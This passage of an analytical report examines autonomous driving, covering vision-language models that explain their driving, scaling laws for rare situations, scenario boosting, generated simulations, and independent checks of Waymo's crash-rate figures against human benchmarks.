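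| Plus rewards for explanations and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for explanations, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its explanations, the explanations' score rose by almost half, but they matched the model's path less often and the path error grew. Adding a reward for agreement between explanation and path reversed both effects. Close encounters fell sharply only when NVIDIA penalised unsafe paths directly, which it could also do with a model that writes no explanations.

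### Learning from reasons without writing them

Huang and colleagues at UCLA and Motional tested whether written reasons help when used only for training. Their dataset, nuReasoning, contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Motional's driving logs. Google's Gemini rated clips for difficulty, and human experts confirmed 82% of those it selected. Spatial labels give the positions and movements of nearby objects. Decision labels state what the driver did and give a reason, and counterfactual labels rate other possible actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Gemini drafted both of these, and experts who checked them initially agreed with 85% of the decision labels and 76% of the counterfactual labels. Gemini was told where the driver went next when it explained each decision, so its reasons are plausible explanations rather than a record of what the driver was thinking.

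The team trained the same small model, nuVLA, on the same clips with and without these labels. With all the labels, its open-loop planning score rose from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, and its average path error fell from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. The score depends heavily on how closely the model matches the human driver, but the model also stayed on the road more often and caused fewer collisions.

The model achieved these results without writing any text as it planned. A version trained to write out its decision and reasons first scored 70.2, against 70.9 for a comparable version that wrote nothing, and took more than eight times as long. In this experiment, learning to explain driving helped the model, but writing explanations as it drove did not improve its score.

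The benefit may not have much to do with reasoning either. Spatial labels alone, which describe where things are, raised the score to 70.6, almost the same as decision labels alone, which explain what to do. This fits Tesla's practice of training its network to output objects and road boundaries.

Huang and colleagues also tested Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, without training it on their data. It scored 50.5, below every planner trained on the data. This is only weak evidence against the model, because most of the gap came from how closely its driving resembled the human driver's. It avoided causing collisions about as often as three of those planners.

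Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, linked written reasons more closely to specific things in the image. They labelled 416,000 frames from WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of rare events. In each frame, people marked and ranked up to five things that should affect how the car drives, such as a pedestrian or a temporary sign. Language models then wrote what each one meant for the car and how together they led to a decision.

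The team trained eight models on WOD-E2E with and without these labels, and tested them in open loop on 456 frames. With the labels, the average path error over five seconds fell by 7.84 metres, but this figure is misleading because four models not designed for driving started with errors of about 13 metres or more. The error fell from 3.37 to 2.97 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and from 3.49 to 2.94 for Alpamayo-1.5. Their Rater Feedback Scores, which reflect human judgments of possible paths, rose from 7.05 to 7.66 and from 6.66 to 7.81, respectively. Without the labels, Alpamayo-1.5 did slightly worse than the earlier Alpamayo-R1 on both measures.

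The models without the new labels also wrote text, so the experiment compares better reasons with worse ones and doesn't test driving without written reasons. When Bao and colleagues kept the written reasoning but left out the marked locations, Alpamayo-1.5's error was 3.26 metres, and more than half of its improvement disappeared.

### Do the words depend on the scene?

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions with clear images, degraded images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers even without an image, by relying on general knowledge and clues in the question. For example, a model asked what a car on a main road is doing can answer "driving straight on" and will usually be right. If most cars in the test are driving straight on, ordinary scoring won't show that the model is guessing.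 But such guesses fail in rare scenes, where language is supposed to help most.

Vision-language models are also poor at judging space. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about geometry correctly, but gave an object's coordinates accurately enough only 2.4% of the time. The best model trained on nuReasoning did so 52% of the time. No model predicted movement over the next five seconds to within a metre more than 0.2% of the time. A model might therefore write that the woman beside the van could step out, yet be badly wrong about how far away she is. Alpamayo-R1 and nuVLA avoid part of this problem by using a separate decoder to generate the exact path.

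*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to what Endsley calls comprehension. Its 7,285 questions test whether a model can distinguish things that affect the car now from things that could soon affect it and things that don't matter. In the paper's example, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. Most questions had only two possible answers. The best of 13 models got 70.6% right, and four did worse than chance.

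Models that answered these questions well did not plan more accurate paths. Only ten of the 13 models were driving models, so the comparison could have missed a modest link between the two. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on the questions than the general-purpose models they were based on. Teaching a language model to drive can therefore damage the general knowledge that was the reason for using it.

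### Does the stated reason determine the path?

Even an accurate reason may have no effect on the driving. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a model's text may justify an action after the fact. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models by editing their reasons. They took the text that a model had written, changed its meaning, fed it back with the same images and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

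Δ = D(p_edited, p) − D(p_paraphrased, p)

Here p is the original path and D is the average distance between two paths. If reversing the meaning moves the path by 0.8 metres and paraphrasing moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 metres. The researchers then compared this effect with that of blanking the cameras.

For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path, on average, about 16% as far as blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning moved the path only about 3% as far. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning. The strongest edits moved its path 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end, or 19% as far as blanking the cameras.

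Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly linked. That is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but their comparison understates the link in Alpamayo-1.5. A car that suddenly cannot see should change its plan drastically, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move its path by only a metre or so. An average shift of 0.64 metres suggests the text has a real but limited influence.

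Another of their tests, which is harder to explain away, checked whether a model's path went in the direction its text stated. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. Alpamayo-R1's did so in 59 of 121. The test is crude, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend will still end up to the right of where it was heading. AutoVLA matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but it also receives driving instructions, which could make its text and path agree even if neither affects the other. Still, the Alpamayo results are far below the agreement score of 0.85 that NVIDIA reported. A model's paths should at least end further left when it writes "left" than when it writes "right", but the median end positions of Alpamayo-1.5's two groups of paths were only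 one centimetre apart.

Manalu and colleagues also used software to remove the object that a model had named as its reason. The new text never referred to the missing object as if it were still there, but the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's written plan was first to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the written plan was to nudge left for another vehicle, but the path hardly changed. Panda and colleagues had also found only a loose link between the language model's summary and the path when they edited images given to Alpamayo 1.

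A model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what the model detected than of why it chose a path. It could show whether a car recognised a road closure, as Elluswamy suggests. But if a regulator asked the car why it drove into the closed road, as Kendall imagines, the regulator should trust the answer less.

Song and colleagues, whose work Manalu and colleagues summarise, trained driving models with and without written reasoning and images. Planning could remain strong without either, but it got worse when they removed the background information that the models received as text. They concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of planning rather than a cause of it. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to plan without written reasoning, but not whether a model that has learned to write reasoning ignores it when planning. Manalu and colleagues' edits address that question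 more directly.

### Delay, and language as an adviser

Writing out the reasoning also takes time. The table gives the published delays and the distance a car at 40 km/h would travel while the model writes and plans.

| Model | Without written reasons | With written reasons | Distance travelled with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 29 ms | 99 ms | 1.1 m |
| nuVLA | 202 ms | 1,712 ms | 19 m |
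| SteerVLA | – | 2,510 ms | 28 m |
| Models trained on AnchorReasoning | – | 4,500–7,000 ms | 50–78 m |

The teams used different hardware, so we can't use these figures to rank the designs. The length of the text also affects speed. Alpamayo-R1 wrote about 40 tokens in NVIDIA's timing test, while the models trained on AnchorReasoning wrote 350 to 400. NVIDIA's result shows that writing a brief reason need not make a car dangerously slow to react. The other models would be too slow in the example of the woman beside the van, where the car has less than a second to start braking.

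Alternatively, the language model can guide a faster planner, as in Waymo's system. SteerVLA, the system by Gao and colleagues, also divides these tasks between two models. The first describes the scene and then writes an instruction, such as to accelerate cautiously and steer slightly left around a construction site. The second receives the instruction and the camera image, but not the description, and plans the path. For the training data, Gemini converted recorded speeds and paths into detailed instructions, and the descriptions came from the simulator's object data.

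Gao and colleagues tested SteerVLA in closed loop on Bench2Drive against SimLingo, a single model that also writes a short instruction before its path. SimLingo had a driving score of 85.9. Dividing the work between two models raised the score to 88.8 with the same training labels, and to 90.7 with more detailed instructions and scene descriptions. The descriptions can therefore account for at most 1.9 points of the 4.8-point gain, and perhaps much less, since the researchers did not test them separately from the new instructions. In open loop, on real recordings from nuScenes, SteerVLA did about as well as existing methods.

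The simulator also paused while SteerVLA worked. Each decision took 2.51 seconds, but only a twentieth of a second passed in the simulation between decisions. On a real road, the planner would have to keep driving on an instruction more than two seconds old, and Gao and colleagues did not test this. They say they did not try to speed the system up and plan to do so before using it in a real car.

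Advice that is three seconds old is good enough for some hazards. A burning vehicle visible from far away will still be there, and so will the road worker if the car has already stopped at the sign. When a person steps into the lane, the fast planner has to react without the adviser. An adviser can therefore help a car decide whether to wait, turn round or take another lane, but it cannot make up for a planner that misses immediate dangers.

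Separating the two models may also preserve more of the adviser's general knowledge, because engineers don't have to train it to produce exact paths. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, and Chembu and colleagues' results suggest that such training can cause a large loss of this knowledge. Engineers can also easily test whether the planner follows instructions, for example by giving it the instruction "stop" in a thousand scenes and counting how often it stops.

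## Whether more data and simulation can cover rare situations

Whether training on more examples can make a car safe enough depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are, how often each occurs, and how much a network learns about one kind from the others.

### Two fleets with the same number of surprises

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) estimated that a company would need about a billion miles of testing to show that its cars have a critical accident less than once in 100 million miles. That distance equals 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then asked how much safer the cars would be if engineers fixed every problem they found during testing.

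Suppose two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One faces 100 equally common kinds of surprise, and the other faces a million equally common kinds.

| | Fleet facing 100 kinds | Fleet facing a million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 1 trillion miles |
| Surprises met in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
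| Kinds met | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, almost all of them once |
| Average distance between surprises after fixing every kind met | Over 20 billion miles | 1.001 million miles |

Both engineering teams did the same amount of work, but only one made its cars safer. In general, if kind i occurs at a rate of rᵢ per mile, the rate of surprises left after M miles is

R = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢM)

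Real roads probably have both common and rare surprises. Suppose half of all surprises come from 100 kinds and half from a million rarer kinds. After a billion miles, the distance between surprises would have almost doubled, which looks like rapid progress. Doubling it again would take more than a trillion miles. Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling.

The calculation assumes that every fix works, but the failed attempt to retrain Waymo's cars for school buses casts doubt on that. It also assumes that fixing one kind of surprise doesn't help with the others, which matters much more. Suppose the million kinds fall into 1,000 families, and learning to handle one kind lets the cars handle the rest of its family. After a billion miles, the fleet would have met about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would have risen to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.001 million.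 The heavy tail is therefore a strong argument against fixing problems one by one, but a weaker one against relying on a network that generalises well.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman wrote that it would help to work out whole classes of unusual situation from the ones already observed, but that cars would also need to detect surprises and stay safe when they occur. Koopman, Kane and Black warned in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that the usual calculations for road testing treat failures as random and independent, even though every car in a fleet runs the same software and has the same defects. A billion uneventful miles in dry cities would be weak evidence of how those cars would behave on the first day of snow.

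### Mobileye's theorem

At Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reach a similar conclusion by studying how networks learn. They accept the "bitter lesson" that general methods improve with scale, but argue that the improvement is too slow for safety. They start from a *scaling law*, a formula for how a network's error falls as its training data grows:

error ∝ N^(−α)

If the error is proportional to N^(−α), N is the number of training examples and α sets how fast the error falls. When α is 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the error by only about a fifth. To cut it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, a factor of 10,000, a company would need 10,000^(1/0.1) = 10⁴⁰ times as much data, which nobody could collect.

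The answer is extremely sensitive to α. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that α is typically below 0.1, and cite DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study of language models. But in that study's best-known fit, the exponent for data was about 0.28, after subtracting the error that no amount of data could remove. With an exponent of 0.28, the requirement would fall from 10⁴⁰ to about 10¹⁴ times the data, which is still far more than a company that has already recorded millions of hours could collect.

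Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, try to explain why α is so small. They consider a simple network with one hidden layer that chooses between two answers. In 90% of its training examples, both answers are equally good, so the recorded answer is random. These examples represent the many moments when a driver could reasonably do either of two things. The other 10% belong to rare types, each with one right answer. The frequency of the i-th most common rare type is proportional to i^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail. The right answers can be assigned at random, so learning one rare type does not help the network learn another.

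The proof has four steps:

1. In T training examples, a rare type with frequency p appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes one of the network's adjustable numbers in the right direction, so the total useful push is proportional to pT.
2. The common examples push the same number up or down at random, because their recorded answers are coin tosses. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √T. If the network's input has d dimensions, only a small part of each push affects this number, which reduces the total to about √(T/d).
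3. The network learns the rare type once the useful push is at least as large as the random one. This requires T to be at least about 1/(dp²), so a type that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many examples.
4. Let ε be the combined frequency of all the types that the network has not yet learned. If the most common of these is type i, then ε is proportional to i^(1−β), while the frequency p of that type is proportional to i^(−β). Combining these with step 3 gives ε ∝ T^(−α), where

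α = (β − 1) / (2β)

With β = 1.25, α is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, the value used in the claim about 10⁴⁰. With β = 2, α would be 0.25, and the same improvement would take 10¹⁶ times the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua did not measure β on real roads, but they note that 1.25 gives an exponent close to those they attribute to existing networks.

The coin tosses account for only part of the difficulty. If the network could learn each rare type perfectly the first time it appeared, α would be (β − 1)/β, or 0.2 when β is 1.25. It would still need 10²⁰ times the data, because so many types would not have appeared yet. This is Koopman's heavy tail again, and it depends on the same assumption that rare situations have nothing in common. A network that has learned to stop for a cyclist lying in the road has presumably learned something about a fallen motorcyclist, but the theorem does not account for this.

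The theorem is also about a very small network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that larger networks do worse because noise builds up from layer to layer. Both of their 2026 pieces are opinion posts on Mobileye's website, with no mention of peer review. Mobileye sells driving systems and uses the remedy the posts recommend. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had reached much the same view in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), which described cases where an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than one built from meaningful parts.

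### What more data has achieved so far

The largest published study of scaling in driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It covers 84 models trained on data from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models received a map, the state of the traffic lights and the recent movements of other road users, but no camera images. They predicted how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds.

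Prediction error fell steadily as Waymo increased computing power, model size and data together. The models also failed less often in 30-second driving simulations, where a failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. This is encouraging for Tesla and Wayve because it shows that scale can improve driving as well as prediction. However, the best-fitting formula included a constant amount of error that more computing power would not remove. The researchers suspect that this error came from the limits of their data and the simplified inputs, but could not rule out that some of it is inherent in predicting traffic.

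Baniodeh and colleagues reported separate trends for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but not for common and rare situations. A model could fail far less often overall because it handles ordinary junctions better, while still handling construction zones as badly as before.

A study led by NVIDIA, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to comparing the two. The researchers trained a simple end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving, of which about 92% was lane keeping, 5% turns and 3% lane changes. As the data grew, the error fell more slowly for lane changes than for lane keeping. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce the lane-keeping error to about 55% of its starting value, but the lane-changing error only to 64%.

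Further gains also required increasing amounts of driving. The team estimated that reducing the overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000. A larger network matched the smaller network's best lane-changing error with 78% fewer hours of data, and its best lane-keeping error with 64% fewer. Some of the difficulty with lane changing, the less common manoeuvre, therefore came from the size of the network rather than a shortage of examples.

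Naumann and colleagues also tested their models in closed loop, on simulated highways with little traffic. The distance a model drove before leaving the road stopped increasing at about 1 km, after 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to the way errors compound when a model learns only by imitation.

The most useful evidence on rare cases comes from *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker Li Auto. They sorted 4 million short recordings into 23 types of scenario. As the number of recordings (N) grew, the average path error fell in proportion to N^(−0.188), which is slow but faster than Mobileye's exponent of 0.1 implies. In closed-loop tests, safety scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off somewhere between 200,000 and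 700,000 recordings.

The team then picked a type of situation that the model handled badly, moving from a side road onto a main road. Only 643 of the 2 million training recordings showed it. When the team raised that number to 1,485 and kept the total the same, the error on that type fell by 17%. On the study's overall trend, cutting the average error by 17% would take more than 3 million extra recordings. Several hundred well-chosen examples can therefore help far more than a much larger number of ordinary ones, if engineers know which type to look for.

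Zheng and colleagues also tested the assumption that Koopman's calculation and Mobileye's theorem share. They removed two types of scenario from the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle on a highway. A model trained on 50,000 recordings did worse on the missing types than on similar types it had seen. With 2 million recordings, the gap narrowed sharply, and the model steered around highway obstacles more accurately than it handled the similar types. It had apparently combined fast driving with steering around obstacles at low speed, both of which were in its training data. This is good evidence that rare situations do fall into families. But the test was open-loop, and the missing situations only required combining familiar skills, which cannot teach a model a new fact, such as that brown water may be deep.

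None of these studies measured situations as rare as the ones that worry Koopman. The term "long tail" is loose even in datasets built to cover rare situations. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset that includes accidents and road closures, but also overtaking, lane changes and driving at night. The last three are uncommon in recordings, but every engineer expects them. We know that performance on uncommon manoeuvres can improve more slowly than on common ones, but nobody has published a curve showing how performance improves with more data for floods or road workers' stop signs.

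We also can't use these curves to predict crash rates. Zheng and colleagues measure error as the distance from a human driver's path, which a safe car doesn't need to bring close to zero. At their exponent, cutting this error by a factor of 10,000 would take about 10²¹ times the data, but that isn't an estimate of how much data safe driving requires. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's extrapolation has a similar weakness because it uses a network's training error as a measure of danger.

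### Training on the worst scenario instead of the average

Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows the practical value of looking for the right recordings. Tesla does this with software in its cars that selects unusual clips. By 2022, Mobileye was searching its archive using ordinary language. Intel, then its owner, said that year that Mobileye could find thousands of examples of even extremely rare conditions in 200 petabytes of data within seconds. Such searches can't find situations that the cars haven't recorded.

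Engineers also have to make sure the network learns from the rare situations they find, because a rare situation has almost no effect on the average error that training normally minimises. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Suppose this accounts for one training example in a million, and the network's error is 1 on the fallen rider and 0.01 on everything else. Halving the error on the rider would reduce the average by 0.0000005. Reducing the error on everything else by 1% would reduce the average by 0.0001, 200 times as much, so training will favour ordinary driving.

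The opposite extreme is to minimise the error on the single worst example, an approach that Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, explored. In a large set of driving data, however, the worst example may simply have the wrong label, and a network that concentrates on it will learn a mistake. Mobileye's compromise, which it calls *scenario boosting*, is to find the worst scenario and average over many examples of it:

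min_θ max_s E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and s is a scenario that can be described in words, such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. G(s) is a collection of varied examples of that scenario, each with an input x and a right answer y. ℓ is the network's error on one example, and E is the average over the collection. One mislabelled image barely changes that average, but a real weakness raises it because the weakness affects the whole collection. In the example above, training would prioritize the fallen rider first.

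Mobileye's theorem suggests that the number of training examples needed is proportional to 1/p², where p is how often a scenario appears in training. Making a scenario 100 times more common would therefore cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 10,000.

Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool, carries out the search by using a vision-language model to examine the driving network's failures and propose a cause. In one example, the proposed cause was that the network underrated people whose head or legs were hidden. Meteor then searched for scenes such as "torso visible, no legs", and the next step was to check whether the network did significantly worse on them than on average. If so, the examples go into the training data. When Mobileye has too few real examples, a second tool, Genario, generates more, varying the light, weather and position of objects.

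The method can only work on scenarios that Meteor proposes, and Meteor starts from recorded failures. If the data labels a road worker's hand-held sign as an ordinary stop sign, a network that makes the same mistake will appear to be right, and Meteor will have no failure to analyze. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) also says that the tool is not meant to find "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so unusual that they will hardly ever recur. Leaving these out is a sensible use of effort, but if the tail is as heavy as Koopman fears, they may account for a large share of the risk. Mobileye's posts describe how Meteor works but do not report how much it has reduced any driving system's failures.

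### What a simulator can teach about events it has never recorded

If a fleet has never encountered a situation, engineers can try to simulate it. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces lidar readings as well as images, and it can turn a video from a dashcam or phone into a simulation. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the scene, or set the weather and other conditions by describing them in words. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant on the road and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

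Waymo's cars have presumably recorded few elephants, but the internet has many videos of them. A general-purpose model can therefore add information missing from a driving fleet's recordings, much as a language model can add information about parades. It can also combine familiar things in new ways, and this kind of variety helped Zheng and colleagues' model with highway obstacles.

The model can't reliably supply facts missing from its training data. It may generate a convincing elephant, but the animal's reaction to an approaching car will be a guess unless the training videos showed something similar. Floods are a more practical problem. A generated flood can look right on camera while the simulated car drives through half a metre of water unharmed. A planner that trains in this simulator by trial and error will learn that floods are safe. Engineers can prevent this by adding the physics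 of deep water to the simulator, but that knowledge then comes from them and not from the generated video.

Simulation also depends on someone thinking to request a rare event, such as a flood. In a 2018 talk, Koopman warned that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Generative models weaken this objection a little, since they can vary a scene in ways that no engineer specified. In 2026 Koopman wrote that generated data might help with unusual combinations, but bet that it would not be enough, because a generative model is built from statistics about what usually happens.

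The evidence so far supports a limited role for generated scenes. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that converts ordinary single-camera videos into scenes from several cameras, as a self-driving car would record them. Adding these scenes to the training data made driving models more robust to rare events in closed-loop tests. But the benefit depended more on how closely the source videos matched the rare events in the test than on how much video was added. The tests took place in a simulator, so they don't show how much the models would improve on a real road.

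Simulated traffic has a related weakness. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that current models of driver behaviour often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, even when fitted to real data, mainly because they represent rare behaviour poorly. The paper proposes a formula that gives extreme behaviour more weight. Until simulated drivers do unexpected things about as often as real ones, a low collision rate in simulation may only mean that the simulated traffic was too predictable.

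A company could test generated scenes more directly by keeping all its real recordings of one rare event, such as flooded roads, out of training. It would train one model with generated floods and another without them, then test both on the real recordings. If the first model did clearly better, it would have learned something true about floods from the generated scenes.

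## How crash rates are measured, and what they say about rare conditions

Simulators and recordings can't show how often a car crashes on real streets. Waymo's cars have driven far enough without a human driver for us to measure this for most kinds of crash, and the results are very good. But we can learn almost nothing from these figures about how the cars handle floods, unusual roadworks and other conditions that make up a tiny share of the miles.

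### What goes into a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. To compare a fleet of automated cars with human drivers, researchers multiply the human crash rate by the fleet's mileage, which gives the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance.

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers requires counting the same kind of crash for both. Until June 2025, American regulators made companies report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. People generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). On Waymo's safety data page, 41% of the company's reported collisions, excluding those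 with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Researchers therefore set a severity threshold, such as a reported injury, an airbag deployment or a serious injury. A higher threshold makes the human and self-driving counts easier to match but leaves fewer crashes to count.

People also fail to report many crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes that cause injuries. If police record only 68 of every 100, the true injury-crash rate for human drivers is 47% higher than the recorded one. Waymo corrects for this in injury crashes but not in airbag deployments or serious injuries. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

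An automated fleet's crash rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes. The fleet's rate includes every one of its cars that crashes, and a single crash often involves more than one vehicle. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 as the benchmark would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

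Finally, some streets are more dangerous than others. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match where its cars drive:

h = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the human crash rate in area i, and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their citywide average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet drives 60% of its miles downtown, the right benchmark is 4.4. A fleet with 2.2 crashes per million miles would be 50% below that benchmark, but only 21% below the citywide average.

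### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes of this type than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

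By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo used the same methods for its latest figures, which include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
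| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows are derived from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals were calculated using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and treating the human rate as exact, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

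The pedestrian figure is the most relevant to the woman beside the van. People step out from behind parked vehicles often enough that cars that handled this badly would have hit far more than seven pedestrians. Waymo argues from its low crash rates that its cars must be able to cope with many of the challenging situations people face. The argument is convincing for situations that come up regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out or another driver running a red light, but it gets weaker as situations become rarer.

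Rear-end collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the release, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### What independent researchers accept and dispute

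Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024, covering Waymo, Cruise and other companies. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property, incidents that weren't crashes and cases in which a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or possibly for only 22% of them.

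Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The interval around the 68% reduction is about 60% to 76%, accounting only for chance. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82%, even though the two teams corrected for under-reporting in different ways. This agreement is strong evidence that Waymo's low overall rate does not result from its methods of analysis.

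The two analyses appear to differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They measured different outcomes over different years. IIHS also used a human crash rate for the whole urban area, without weighting it towards the denser streets where Waymo drives most, which may have understated Waymo's advantage.

The study is independent, but it relies on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify these descriptions and found gaps. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. In 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, it classified the crash as too minor to report because the description didn't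 mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided the second problem by checking a separate airbag field.

Jang also examined the effect of empty cars. Among driverless crashes above a severity threshold, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. But about half of the driverless cars were empty. When they carried passengers, 44% of crashes injured someone, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that its cars have fewer violent crashes, though empty cars still make the injury figures look somewhat better.

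The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. If removing drunk, tired and distracted drivers halved the human crash rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's would still be 37% lower. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, used insurance claims to make a stricter comparison. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent car models, compared with 92% fewer than drivers in general.

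Ride-hail drivers are another natural comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars with them in San Francisco and found that cars with safety drivers crashed about as often. It had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". It mainly criticizes the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

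### Why Tesla's figures don't compare with Waymo's

Elluswamy claims that driving with Tesla's supervised software is twice as safe as driving manually. This figure measures the software and the supervising driver together. Supervision can create its own risks. IIHS points out that it is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much.

Crash rates also depend on where people use the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tesla drivers have 3 crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on highways, whether or not the software is on. If 80% of the miles with the software on are on highways, its crash rate is 1.0 per million miles. If only 40% of manual miles are on highways, the manual rate is 2.0. The software would appear twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. A fair comparison would have to rule out this effect. Waymo's comparison avoids it by leaving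 out freeways for both its cars and human drivers.

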